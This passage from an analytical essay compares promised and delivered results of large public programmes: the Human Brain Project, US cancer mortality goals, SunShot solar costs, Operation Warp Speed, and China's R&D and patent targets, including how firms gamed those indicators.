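Some scientists also think the revised project achieved too little. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who belonged to it, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who left after signing the open letter, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work. The usual answer is that infrastructure produces results later, as other scientists use it. That is plausible for an atlas, which can remain useful for decades, but a promise of later results can excuse any outcome unless it includes a date and a way to measure them. One test would be how many discoveries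 outside scientists make that they could not have made without EBRAINS. Another is whether anyone besides the Commission will fund it. In March 2023 the Commission rejected an application for €38 million to keep EBRAINS running, then reopened the call, and in January 2024 it launched a €38 million project to develop the platform until 2026.

### Keeping the first promise on record

A funder could keep a public register of goals, which would let it credit sensible revisions and still preserve the original promises. Each entry would give the goal's original wording, who stated it and when, the deadline, and what would count as success. If the project changed a goal, it would keep the old entry and add a new one recording the date of the change, the reason, who asked for it, and how much money had already been spent. The final evaluators would have to report on every entry, including the abandoned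 ones. Public clinical trial registries already work roughly this way. Researchers can change what they plan to measure, but readers can still see the earlier versions.

For the Human Brain Project, the first entry might read, "The project's director stated the goal of simulating the human brain at cellular level by 2023. The project dropped this as a main goal in 2015, during a first phase with a budget of €55 million, after mediators found it overly ambitious. The simulation was not delivered." The next entry would describe the infrastructure, which was due to join the official roadmap in 2018 and joined in 2021. Together, the entries would show that the project failed at its most famous goal, changed course early and mostly delivered what it promised next.

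The register should include promises made in speeches and press releases as well as in contracts, because otherwise a project can advertise one goal and be judged only on another. It should also record the budget. In 2013 the Commission announced €2 billion for the two winning projects, €1 billion each. The European Office of Cyprus' *European Commission has published reports on the ten-year achievements*, a notice about the final assessments of both projects, gives their combined budget at launch as €1.2 billion.

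## Numerical targets for cancer deaths, solar power and Covid-19 vaccines

The Human Brain Project rewrote its main goal, so its evaluators could choose which version to judge. Three American efforts set targets that outsiders could check more easily, for cancer death rates, the cost of solar electricity and doses of Covid-19 vaccine. Their delivery ratios range from less than a quarter to slightly over one. However, sponsors stated some of these targets in more than one way, and the ratio depends on which version is used. The solar effort had the best ratio, but it owed much of its success to Chinese factories.

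### The National Cancer Institute's goal for 2000

In 1985 the National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, adopted the goal of halving the country's cancer death rate by 2000. Its staff defined this as a rate 50 per cent below the one they projected for 2000, according to *NCAB Approves Year 2000 Report* in the trade newsletter The Cancer Letter. In *The Next Fifteen Years*, the institute's director, Vincent DeVita, instead described it as half the 1980 rate.

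The projection assumed that cancer, especially lung cancer, would keep rising, so half the projected rate was an easier target than half the 1980 rate. Using a projection makes some sense, because it is meant to estimate what would have happened without the programme. But the institute used its own projection, and a higher projected rate made the target easier to meet.

The institute used age-adjusted rates, which show how many people would have died if the population's mix of ages had stayed the same. The adjustment matters because older people get more cancer. *Meeting the Healthy People 2020 Objectives to Reduce Cancer Mortality* (Weir, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) found that the number of Americans dying of cancer rose between 1975 and 2009 while the age-adjusted rate fell. *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar, 1997) described critics who thought age adjustment inappropriate for cancer because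 the trends differ between age groups. That is a good reason to publish the rates for each age group as well, but raw death counts would be a worse test of a national target than age-adjusted rates.

DeVita estimated that halving the share of people who smoked by 1990 would lower the death rate by 15 per cent, and that fuller screening for breast and cervical cancer would lower it by 3 per cent. Giving every patient the best existing treatment would add 10 to 15 per cent, and treatments expected soon would add 10 per cent. These add up to 38 to 43 per cent. The rest of the promised reduction presumably had to come from changes in diet, which the institute was still studying in clinical trials.

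The goal was missed on either baseline. In 1999 the rate was 200.8 deaths per 100,000 people, according to HHS, the federal health department, which would be half the starting rate only if that had been about 400. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) reports that even among men, who die of cancer more often than women, the rate peaked at 279.8 in 1990.

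Their figures also set an upper limit on the delivery ratio. Death rates rose between 1970 and about 1990, so the 1980 rate was probably between the 1970 level and the peak. By 2006 the rate for men was 11 per cent below its 1970 level and 21 per cent below its peak, while for women the falls were 6 and 12 per cent. Against a promised fall of 50 per cent, the ratio was therefore at most 0.42 for men and 0.24 for women, even six years after the deadline.

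The institute's advisers foresaw the failure. In May 1992 Alfred Haynes, who chaired the advisory board for cancer prevention, said the objectives were motivating and useful "but they were wishful thinking", according to The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Begins Reassessment Of Year 2000 Goals*. Peter Greenwald, who ran the institute's prevention division, by then expected only modest falls in mortality during the 1990s.

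Part of the problem was the delay between quitting smoking and a lower risk of cancer. A smoker's risk of lung cancer takes about ten years to halve after quitting, so DeVita's calculation required smoking to halve by 1990. The institute's target was for adult smoking to fall from 33.8 per cent in 1983 to 15 per cent by 2000, and the 1990 figure of 25.4 per cent was roughly on schedule. The institute could therefore have met its smoking target for 2000 and still missed its mortality target for the same year. Screening was also behind the plan, which called for 80 per cent of women aged 40 to 70 to have a mammogram every year. By 1990, about 40 per cent had had one in the previous two years.

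The institute had made the goal conditional on funding, which The Cancer Letter's *NCI Details How Year 2000 Goal Can Be Reached* put at nearly $1.5 billion in 1986, rising to more than $2 billion a year by 1990. More money might have sped up screening and clinical trials, but it would have had less influence on smoking. Greenwald noted that cigarette prices had nearly tripled since 1980, almost entirely because of manufacturers' price increases rather than higher taxes. If higher prices persuaded people to quit, manufacturers' pricing contributed to the progress that did occur.

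### Halving the death rate by 2015, or by 2047

In 1996 the American Cancer Society, a charity, challenged the country to halve its cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. It acknowledged that no single organisation could achieve this, so the target was not a forecast of the charity's own impact. The baseline was favourable because the rate had peaked around 1990 and was already falling when the charity announced its goal.

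The cancer death rate fell by 26 per cent, a delivery ratio of 0.52, according to figures from the American Cancer Society (2016). The charity estimated the 2015 rate by extending the trend from 2010 to 2014. Its later *Progress Report* (2016) gave a measured fall of 24.2 per cent between 1991 and 2013, so the estimate is unlikely to be far off.

| Change in death rate, 1990–2015 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
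| All cancers | −32% | −22% |
| Lung | −45% | −8% |
| Colon and rectum | −47% | −44% |
| Prostate | −53% | |
| Breast | | −39% |
| All other cancers | −13% | −17% |

The charity credited tobacco control, earlier detection and better treatment. It did not say how much each contributed, but the results for individual cancers give some idea.

The fall in lung cancer deaths mostly reflects prevention. Between 1965 and 1983, the share of men who smoked fell by a third, from 52 to 34.8 per cent, while the share of women who smoked fell by only a seventh, from 34.2 to 29.5 per cent. Since changes in smoking take a decade or more to affect lung cancer deaths, this difference would help explain why deaths later fell so much further among men. Treatment could hardly have produced such a gap, because men and women with lung cancer receive much the same care.

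In a large New York trial, screening cut breast cancer deaths by 30 per cent among women over 50. The national death rate from breast cancer fell by 39 per cent. Screening can't account for all of that fall, because many women were not being screened and some already had been in 1990, so better treatment probably contributed a good deal. The evidence for colorectal cancer is more mixed. New cases began to fall after 1985, which Greenwald thought might reflect both earlier detection and changes in diet. Trials had shown that additional treatment after surgery saved some patients.

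Death rates from the remaining cancers come closest to showing the effect of treatment, because most of these cancers lack a good screening test. They are still a rough guide, since smoking causes several of these cancers. The rates fell by 13 to 17 per cent in 25 years, whereas DeVita had expected treatment to lower the overall cancer death rate by 20 to 25 per cent in about 15 years.

None of this shows what the target itself achieved, since doctors and health departments had plenty of other reasons to fight cancer.

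In February 2022 President Joe Biden relaunched the Cancer Moonshot, a federal initiative, with the goal of cutting the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half over 25 years. The deadline is 2047, so it is far too early to calculate a delivery ratio. Halving the rate by then would require a fall of about 2.7 per cent a year. Between 2001 and 2015 the rate fell by 1.5 per cent a year, according to the American Cancer Society. At that pace it would be 31 per cent lower after 25 years, a delivery ratio of about 0.6.

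Banik, Ruan and colleagues, in *Shooting for the Moon*, estimated a similar figure for Canada, where existing measures could prevent around 30 per cent of cancer deaths by 2050. The American Cancer Society found that the cancer death rate among college graduates was falling by 2.6 per cent a year, almost fast enough to halve it in 25 years. This suggests that existing methods could close much of the gap. But graduates tend to smoke less and earn more, and a cancer programme can't easily give everyone else those advantages.

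### SunShot and the price of solar panels

The U.S. Department of Energy launched the SunShot Initiative in 2011 to make solar electricity competitive without subsidies by 2020. Its target for utility-scale plants, which are large solar farms that sell power to the grid, was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, equivalent to a construction cost of about $1 per watt of capacity. In September 2017 the department announced that the industry had reached 6 cents, three years early (*Energy Department Announces Achievement of SunShot Goal*, 2017).

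Fu, Feldman and colleagues (2017), in *U.S. Solar Photovoltaic System Cost Benchmark*, a report from one of the U.S. Department of Energy's own laboratories, estimated that a plant with panels at a fixed angle cost $1.03 per watt in early 2017. The department's target was $1.00 in 2010 dollars, the units used in its *SunShot Vision Study* (2012). Consumer prices had risen by about 12 per cent since 2010, so the 2017 cost was about $0.92 in 2010 dollars. The department had promised a fall of $2.40 from the 2010 level of $3.40, and the actual fall was $2.48, a delivery ratio of 1.03.

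The estimate comes from a cost model. Greentech Media's *DOE Officially Marks SunShot’s $1 per Watt Goal for Utility-Scale Solar* explained that it excludes subsidies and assumes the average climate of Kansas City, so developers in sunnier places with tax credits were already offering lower prices. From 2016, Fu and colleagues based the electricity cost on panels that turn to follow the sun, because developers had switched to them. That was reasonable, but it means the 2010 and 2017 figures describe different kinds of plant.

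The department's success covered only part of the original goal. According to Power Magazine's *U.S. Utility-Scale PV Meets Subsidy-Free Price Target Three Years Early*, SunShot first set a target of 6 cents for solar power generally, and only later gave commercial and home systems their own targets of about 7 and 9 cents. In 2017 those systems still cost 11 and 16 cents, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017). The stated utility-scale target also varied a little. Lidija Sekaric, who led SunShot's work on solar panels, gave it as 5 cents in Greentech Media's *SunShot Program Your Tax Dollars at Work Growing Solar*, a price the industry had not reached.

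SunShot did not necessarily cause the fall. The U.S. Department of Energy had forecast in its *$1/Watt White Paper* what would happen "if no new program is launched", with separate figures for the panels (modules) and for everything else.

| Cost per watt, 2010 dollars | 2010 | Forecast for 2016 without SunShot | Target | Early 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | $1.70 | $1.05 | $0.50 | $0.31 |
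| Everything else | $1.70 | $1.15 | $0.50 | $0.61 |
| Total | $3.40 | $2.20 | $1.00 | $0.92 |

(The last column converts Fu and colleagues' figures. The white paper's estimates used different methods, so small differences mean little.)

Modules account for $1.39 of the $2.48 fall, or 56 per cent. Module costs fell well below their target, while other costs, such as construction, wiring and electronics, were about a fifth above theirs. If modules had cost the department's target of $0.50, the whole system would have cost $1.11 and SunShot would not yet have met its target.

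The world market, much more than SunShot, set the price of modules. In early 2016 the full system still cost about $1.29 per watt in 2010 dollars, well above the target, but the cost then fell by nearly 30 per cent in a year. pv magazine's *NREL: U.S. fixed-tilt solar plant costs fall to $1.03/watt-DC* (2017) attributed most of this fall to a collapse in module prices, caused largely by a mismatch between supply and demand in China. The department also gave low module prices as the main reason.

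Crediting SunShot with the whole difference between $2.20 and $0.92 depends on trusting the department's forecast, which went wrong almost immediately. The forecast was that module prices would fall to $1.05 by 2016 without a new programme, but Sekaric reported that they were already $1.03 at the end of 2011 because of stiff competition from China. SunShot was less than a year old then and can have had almost nothing to do with the fall.

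A fairer upper limit excludes modules. Other costs were $0.54 lower than the department had forecast they would be without SunShot ($1.15 − $0.61). Even this limit is probably too high, because the forecast may have been too pessimistic about those costs as well. More efficient modules also lowered them, because a plant of a given size needed fewer modules and less labour and hardware for installation.

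SunShot may still deserve some credit for modules, since American research could have helped foreign factories. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) traced the improvements in solar equipment since the 1970s to public and private institutions in many countries, and found that much also came from the semiconductor and electronics industries. With so many contributors, it would be very hard to isolate the effect of one six-year programme.

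### Forecasts that were too pessimistic

SunShot's target had looked ambitious to outsiders. In 2013 analysts at Lux Research predicted that no solar technology would reach $1 per watt by 2020 (*US: SunShot's $1/W target for 2020 unlikely to be met*, pv magazine, 2013). Specialists had been even more cautious. When Curtright, Morgan and Keith surveyed 18 of them for *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies* (2008), only seven thought it more likely than not that any technology would bring module prices down to $0.30 per watt by 2030. The module price was $0.35 in March 2017, or about $0.31 in 2008 dollars.

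In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested cost forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts, who had given a range of likely costs. The rest came from simple statistical models that used only the data available at various past dates.

Each model extends one of two patterns. Under Moore's law, in the broad sense used here, costs fall by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 20 and a panel costs $1.00 when the world has made a million of them, it will cost $0.80 after two million and $0.64 after four million. Wright's law therefore predicts that costs will fall faster when governments or customers buy more.

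The models did better than the experts: their ranges contained the true cost much more often, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods' middle forecasts were too high for five of the six. Meng and colleagues thought this was probably because policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither past data nor expert opinion had captured.

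This is good evidence that technology forecasts can be too pessimistic, but the researchers warn that they covered only one period and a few related technologies, as quoted in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. The forecasts ran for ten years at most. Experts may also do better with a different question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a later paper on geothermal costs, describes a method in which experts rate a technology's complexity instead of guessing its price, and the resulting ranges matched past costs well.

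The forecasters in these studies were also not seeking funding to reach the costs they predicted. A sponsor seeking funding has a reason to be pessimistic about what would happen without its programme, because that makes the programme look more valuable. The Department of Energy's forecast of $2.20 without SunShot may have been an honest mistake of the kind that Meng and colleagues found, but it still made SunShot look more valuable.

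An independent forecast would have made SunShot look less necessary. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* extended the trend in solar costs from 1977 to 2009 and gave an expected cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. SunShot's target was also 6 cents. This doesn't prove that costs would have reached the target without SunShot, because the forecast was for home systems, which still cost 16 cents in 2017, and earlier government programmes had helped to create the trend.

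### Operation Warp Speed

On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. The goal was 300 million doses, with "initial doses available by January 2021". This wording gives a date only for the first doses, although people often shorten the goal to 300 million doses by January.

The delivery ratio depends on which version of the target one uses. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. That is a ratio of 0.21 against the target of 300 million. On the literal wording, the programme met its only deadline, since the first Americans outside clinical trials received the vaccine on 14 December 2020. GAO concluded in February 2021 that the programme had not yet met its production goal, which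 was true on either reading.

The officials in charge seem to have planned for a later date. In choosing vaccines to support, they looked for companies that could each make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021, and they were prepared to wait until the first half of that year for evidence that a vaccine worked. Three successful companies would have produced 300 million doses around the middle of 2021. If the public understood the promise as 300 million by January, it expected them about six months earlier than the officials' criteria required.

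Regulators authorised two Covid-19 vaccines for emergency use in December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus's genetic code. This was faster than for any previous vaccine in the United States. Both vaccines were about 95 per cent effective in trials.

Companies saved much of the time by overlapping steps they normally take one after another. A vaccine usually goes through a small safety trial with fewer than 100 volunteers (phase 1), a larger one to study doses and short-term side effects (phase 2), and then a trial with up to thousands of people to see whether it prevents disease (phase 3). Each phase costs more than the last, so companies like to study the results before paying for the next. One company told GAO that it took three weeks to review its phase 2 data before starting phase 3, instead of the usual six months.

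Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before finishing phase 1. All six companies in the programme still did early safety checks, first collecting data from a small number of people and then continuing to follow them while the larger trial began. At least half of the six also started human trials before completing certain animal studies, relying partly on results from earlier vaccines of the same type.

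Overlapping the trials saved time, but a company that waited for the results before making doses would still have had almost nothing to deliver. Governments therefore placed advance orders, which guaranteed that a company could sell its doses if regulators authorised them and so made it safer to build a factory. Governments also went further by paying for production before the results came in, which meant they would bear the loss if the vaccine failed.

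Suppose a company could spend $500 million making doses of a vaccine while still testing it, and the vaccine has an even chance of failing. Starting early means an expected loss of $250 million in return for a few months of extra sales, so the company might sensibly wait. But those months could be worth far more than $250 million to a country in a pandemic, so it makes sense for the government to pay. By the end of 2020, the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines.

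To reduce the risk that every vaccine would fail, the programme also supported six vaccines using three technologies, two of which had never produced a licensed vaccine. If each vaccine had a 30 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one would work would have been 88 per cent (1 − 0.7⁶). In reality the chances were not independent, because two vaccines of the same type could fail for the same reason, so the officials wanted several types.

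By the end of January, manufacturing problems were the main cause of the dose shortage. Staff at one plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had taken a week to arrive before the pandemic. Too few facilities could put vaccine into vials, and specialised workers were hard to find. The government gave priority to 18 supply contracts, helped technicians get visas and arranged for 16 defence staff to help with quality control. But the two companies with authorised vaccines were contracted to deliver only 200 million doses by the end of March, so the programme would have been 100 million short even if they had delivered in full.

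GAO did not estimate what would have happened without the programme. Some companies had started human trials by the end of March 2020, weeks before the government announced the programme. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, whose vaccine was the first American regulators authorised, developed it without American research money, although they had a large advance order. Without the programme, they would probably have had a vaccine at about the same time. The case that the programme made a difference is stronger for Moderna, which relied on federal money for its trials, and for the number of doses available in the first months. Because demand was worldwide, some of the doses the United States secured would otherwise have gone to other countries, so the global gain was smaller than the American one.

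### How near each technology was to use

| Target | Measured result | Delivery ratio |
|---|---|---|
| National Cancer Institute: half the 1980 death rate by 2000 | By 2006, at most 21% lower for men and 12% for women | At most 0.42 and 0.24, six years late |
| American Cancer Society (charity): half the 1990 death rate by 2015 | 26% lower | 0.52 |
| Cancer Moonshot: half the 2022 death rate by 2047 | Not yet due | None yet |
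| SunShot: utility-scale solar from $3.40 to $1 per watt by 2020 | $0.92 in early 2017 | 1.03 |
| Warp Speed, popular version: 300 million doses by January 2021 | 63.7 million | 0.21 |
| Warp Speed, literal version: first doses by January 2021 | December 2020 | Met |

Technical maturity is one obvious explanation for these results. Solar panels had been on sale for decades when SunShot began, and the programme only needed to make them cheaper. The leading Covid-19 vaccines were less mature but already in human trials when Warp Speed started. That is around level 6 on the nine-level scale the health department uses to track vaccines, where level 9 means a licensed product in use. The science worked on time, and the shortfall came in mass production, which nobody had attempted before for vaccines of the leading type.

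Cancer fits this explanation less well. The National Cancer Institute based its goal on "full, aggressive application of existing knowledge" and gradual progress in treatment, and did not count on a major breakthrough. Smear tests, mammograms and advice to stop smoking were all available in 1985, and in that sense were closer to use than any Covid-19 vaccine was in May 2020.

Much of the difference in results came from who had to act. Warp Speed officials could make much of their progress by paying six companies and their suppliers. SunShot depended on manufacturers and developers who already had commercial reasons to cut costs, and the target it met was for large solar plants rather than panels on millions of roofs. The cancer goal required tens of millions of people to give up smoking, change their diets and attend screening. It also required Congress to fund the work and doctors everywhere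 to adopt the best treatments. Greenwald complained in 1992 that people had concentrated on the institute's mortality projections instead of the effort needed to change behaviour.

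## Patent and research-spending targets in China

China's government depended mainly on firms and provinces to meet its targets for research spending and patents, just as the National Cancer Institute depended on smokers and doctors to reach its goal. The institute had little power over those people, but China's government could offer firms subsidies and tax cuts. Measured by the totals, this worked well. In 2020 the country held about a third more patents per person than planned and only narrowly missed its research-spending target. Economists found that firms had done more research, but also that some had booked ordinary expenses as research or filed patents that protected very little.

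### Targets and reported results

In 2006 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a 15-year plan for science and technology. Cao, Suttmeier and Simon report in *China's 15-year science and technology plan* that the government wanted to raise spending on research and development (R&D) from 1.34 per cent of GDP in 2005 to 2.5 per cent in 2020. It also wanted China to be among the top five countries for invention patents, the kind that examiners check for novelty. Wu (2006) reported an interim R&D target of 2 per cent by 2010 in *Spending on R&D gets boost*.

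Later five-year plans added targets for patents per head. The target for 2020 was 12 invention patents per 10,000 people, as listed in *Indexes of IP Protection and Utilization in the 13th Five-year Plan Period* by China's patent office, CNIPA. From 2021 the government counted only "high-value" invention patents, again with a target of 12.

| Target | Deadline | Reported result | Result ÷ target |
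|---|---|---|---|
| R&D at 2% of GDP | 2010 | Passed in 2013 | Three years late |
| R&D at 2.5% of GDP | 2020 | About 2.4% | 0.96 |
| Science's contribution to growth at 60% | 2020 | 60% (projected) | 1.00 |
| 12 invention patents per 10,000 people | 2020 | 15.8 | 1.32 |
| 12 high-value invention patents per 10,000 people | 2025 | 16 | 1.33 |

The R&D ratio for 2020 falls to 0.91 if it covers only the promised rise from 1.34 per cent. In *China authorizes 530,000 invention patents in 2020*, Sun (2021) gave 15.8 patents per 10,000 people as the number granted that year, but 530,000 patents among 1.4 billion people is fewer than 4 per 10,000. The higher figure must be the total number of patents that China held.

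After missing its target of spending 2.5 per cent of GDP on R&D, the government switched to a target for growth in R&D spending. According to China Briefing's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, the target for 2021 to 2025 was more than 7 per cent a year, and the government has kept it for 2026 to 2030. The new target isn't necessarily easier. If R&D spending grows by 7 per cent a year and the economy by 5 per cent, R&D will rise from 2.8 per cent of GDP in 2025 to about 3.1 per cent in 2030. But the change makes the earlier shortfall harder to track.

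China's record of meeting its targets has improved. CSIS's *National Targets*, a tally by an American think tank, shows that China met 14 of the 22 numerical targets in its 2001–2005 plan, 20 of 23 in the next plan and all 28 in the one after that. These targets cover the whole economy. The improvement could reflect better policy, easier targets or more pressure on the people who report the figures.

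### How a target becomes a narrow patent

Local governments in China turn national targets into their own. For example, the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai unveils socio-economic development targets for 2026-30* (2026) lists a target of about 85 high-value patents per 10,000 residents by 2030, nearly four times the national target of 22. Dang and Motohashi report in *Patent statistics* that many provinces also use the number of patents granted to judge how innovative they are. Local officials therefore have a reason to want more patents, regardless of their value.

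Officials could get more patents by paying for them. Shanghai began subsidising patents in 1999, and by 2007, 29 of 30 provinces had a scheme. The subsidies therefore began before the 2006 plan, although the plan gave officials another reason to keep them. Some provinces refunded the fee for filing an application or having it examined, and firms kept the money even if the examiner rejected the application. Others paid a reward once the patent office granted the patent, from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 yuan in Tibet.

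Suppose a patent would cost a firm 5,000 yuan in fees and bring in 2,000 yuan of extra profit. The firm would not normally apply. If the province refunds the fees and adds a 3,000 yuan reward, the firm gains 5,000 yuan overall, and the province can report one more patent.

Rewarding firms for granted patents also gives them a reason to write narrower claims. A patent's claims list the features of the invention, and a competitor generally infringes only by copying every feature in a claim. A claim to "a bicycle lamp powered by the wheel" covers many lamps. If the firm adds an aluminium case, two red diodes and a rubber roller to the claim, the examiner is less likely to find that the same lamp already exists, but competitors can avoid the patent by using a plastic case. A firm that mainly wants the reward loses little by narrowing its claim.

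### What the subsidies did to patents

Dang and Motohashi studied the effect of subsidies on patenting by matching firms in China's industrial survey with patent records. For 1,419 firms that reported R&D spending, they estimated how patenting varied with the subsidies available in each firm's province, after allowing for the firm's size, industry and R&D in the previous year. They then simulated patenting with and without subsidies for 86 firms with complete records. In the simulation, subsidies had raised a typical firm's applications by 23 per cent and its granted patents by 26 per cent by 2008.

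Dang and Motohashi had expected grants to increase less than applications, because they thought examiners would reject many of the extra applications. Grants did not increase less, and to find out why, they examined 60,244 applications and counted the nouns in each one's main claim, reasoning that every extra feature narrows the claim. Where provinces paid rewards for grants, claims were narrower, and applications with narrower claims were more likely to be granted. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the number of applications and grants, because when they divided firms by ownership, the narrowing was statistically significant only among foreign-funded firms, which they had expected to respond least to local incentives.

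Estimates of how much subsidies increased patent numbers also vary. The abstract of the published version, Dang and Motohashi (2015), gives an increase of more than 30 per cent, while an earlier study it cites, based on provincial data, found 60 per cent for applications. China's 15.8 patents per 10,000 people exceeded its 2020 target of 12. Without subsidies, the figure would have been 12.5 if they had raised patent numbers by 26 per cent, but 9.9, below the target, if they had raised them by 60 per cent. Both calculations are crude because they apply estimates from earlier years to every patent in the country.

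Other economists found no general decline in patent quality. In *China's Patent Subsidy Policy and its Impacts on Invention and Patent Quality*, Wu, Lin and Wu used provincial data from 1995 to 2010 and found that subsidies improved the technological quality of patents but had no significant effect on their economic quality. *Could Government Lead the Way?*, another version of that study, reports gains on various measures of quality. These findings are compatible with narrower patent claims, since a patent can describe sound engineering and still be easy for competitors to avoid. Provincial averages may also miss changes in how individual firms write their applications.

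### A tax cut for spending 3 per cent

The central government also encouraged research through the tax system. Under a programme called InnoCom, firms that qualify as high-tech pay 15 per cent corporate income tax instead of the standard rate, which has been 25 per cent since 2008. One condition is that R&D spending reaches 6 per cent of sales for small firms, 4 per cent for medium-sized ones and 3 per cent for large ones.

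Firms just below the threshold have a strong incentive to reach it. For example, a large firm with sales of 300 million yuan, a profit of 30 million and R&D at 2.9 per cent of sales could reach 3 per cent by spending another 0.3 million yuan. If it met the other conditions, it would save about 3 million in tax.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. The number of firms spikes where R&D spending reaches 3, 4 and 6 per cent of sales, the thresholds for a tax cut, and each spike appears only among firms of the size to which that threshold applies. Without the tax cut, there would be no reason for far more firms to spend 3.1 per cent than 2.9 per cent. Large foreign-owned firms, which had their own tax breaks until 2008, did not cluster at 3 per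 cent before then but did once they lost those breaks.

Chen and colleagues estimated what firms near each threshold would have reported without the programme by fitting a smooth curve to the firms far from it. In 2011 the programme raised reported R&D by 25 per cent among large firms in the affected range, 17 per cent among medium-sized firms and 10 per cent among small ones.

Bunching shows that firms responded, but they may have done so without doing more research. Chinese accounting classes R&D as an administrative expense, along with business travel, office equipment and administrators' salaries, so a firm can raise its reported R&D by relabelling a travel bill. Chen and colleagues found that other administrative costs dropped sharply at the threshold, which should not have happened if firms had reached it only by doing more research. In large firms the drop was 0.8 per cent of sales,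 about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. Sales and other kinds of cost did not change suddenly there.

Some of the drop may be legitimate, because a firm applying for a tax cut has reason to look for research costs it had overlooked. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that a quarter of the drop reflected real changes, and their main results barely changed.

They fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that 24.2 per cent of reported R&D was relabelled. This is an average for large firms that responded to the tax cut, so it does not apply to China's national R&D total. The share ranged from about 4 per cent at the tenth percentile of firms to 42 per cent at the ninetieth. One of the economists, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, described firms as "gaming the system a little bit" in the Duke Chronicle's *Chinese companies leverage 'research and development' for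 tax cuts, study finds* (2018).

The rest of the response was real, with the median responding firm increasing its actual research by 16.4 per cent. Doubling real R&D would raise a firm's productivity by an estimated 9 per cent, and the programme raised average productivity in the affected range by 0.8 per cent. A gain that small would have been undetectable in the much smaller study of Wallonia's clusters.

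InnoCom could still pay for itself despite the relabelling. Chen and colleagues calculated that it would if a doubling of average R&D raised other firms' productivity by at least 6.9 per cent, and they noted that many studies find larger benefits. An ordinary tax credit for every yuan of research would be much cheaper if nobody relabelled, but with relabelling at the estimated level, it would cost more than InnoCom for the same increase in real research. Tax officials would also have to check every firm that claimed the credit.

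Firms can buy patents to help them qualify for InnoCom. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Losses from Trade*, found that the programme appeared to increase the number of patents but lower their quality. Firms that could not get the subsidy had a reason to produce weak patents and sell them to firms that could. An earlier version, *Bureaucratic Bean Counting and Patent Subsidies*, put the loss at 321 yuan per patent and 0.53 billion yuan a year in total, or 42 per cent of what patents had earned before. That implies earlier earnings of only about 1.3 billion yuan a year, which is tiny for an economy of China's size, so the direction of the effect is more believable than the percentage.

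### Fraud, relabelling and lawful effort

These cases involve different kinds of measurement gaming, and a check that catches one can miss the others.

| Kind | Example | What happens in reality | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Reporting research that never took place | Nothing | Check invoices and inspect the work |
| Relabelling | Booking business travel as research | The firm carries on as before | Look for a matching fall in other costs |
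| Lawful effort aimed at the indicator | Narrowing a claim to win a reward | The firm gets a genuine patent of little use | Measure the patent's scope or value |

Chen and colleagues thought firms invented few expenses outright, because China's value-added tax gives the authorities invoices from both sides of a transaction. Invoices help much less against relabelling, such as recording a travel bill as research, because the bill is genuine. Relabelling can be illegal, but the boundary of "research" is vague enough that some firms probably do it in good faith.

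A firm that narrows its claims may break no rule at all. Yet this can waste more than relabelling does, because it takes up the time of engineers, lawyers and patent examiners, while relabelling mostly moves money from the government to the firm. Goodhart's law requires no dishonesty either. (Counting a five-year job as five jobs, as in Canada, is different again, because only the definition changes and nobody's behaviour does.)

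### Real capability grew too

Even so, some of China's progress seems to have been real. In Dang and Motohashi's simulation, patenting grew quickly even without subsidies because firms were spending more on R&D. Firms with more patents also earned higher returns on their assets, which would be unlikely if the patents were mostly worthless.

Evidence that depends less on patent counts supports the same conclusion. The 2006 plan called for China to be among the top five countries for citations of its scientific papers by 2020, and it was already fourth around 2016, according to Study International's *China aims to cement position as scientific powerhouse*. SESEC's *China 15th Five Year Plan* reports that by 2024 China had 1,405 highly cited researchers, a fifth of the world's total. Citations can also be gamed, but provincial patent subsidies and a corporate tax cut can hardly explain these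 citation gains. China's planning agency, NDRC (2026), also cites the country's first top-ten place in the Global Innovation Index, but this is weaker evidence because the index includes patents and R&D spending.

It is harder to say how much of this growth the targets caused. A fast-growing economy with more engineers every year would have done more research anyway, and there is no China without targets to compare it with.

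### Ending the subsidies

In January 2021 China's patent office, CNIPA, acknowledged in its *Notice of the China National Intellectual Property Administration on More Strictly Regulating Patent Applications* that some local governments "blindly pursue quantitative indicators" and that applicants were still filing "abnormal" applications with no aim of protecting an innovation. It ordered local governments to stop subsidising applications by the end of June 2021 and to end all patent subsidies by 2025. SLW's *China to Cancel All Patent Subsidies* (2021) pointed out that the notice came two weeks after the US patent office published a report on the non-market factors behind Chinese filings.

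Until 2025, local governments could still cover up to half of the official fees for invention patents after they were granted, according to AFD China's *China to End All Patent Subsidies*. The cap mattered because Dang and Motohashi had linked rewards for grants to narrow claims. In the invented example, a firm would receive at most 2,500 yuan towards fees of 5,000 yuan, so a patent worth 2,000 yuan would no longer be worth filing. Under a further notice in 2022, local governments had to cut their support by at least 25 percentage points a year until it reached zero, according to Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022).

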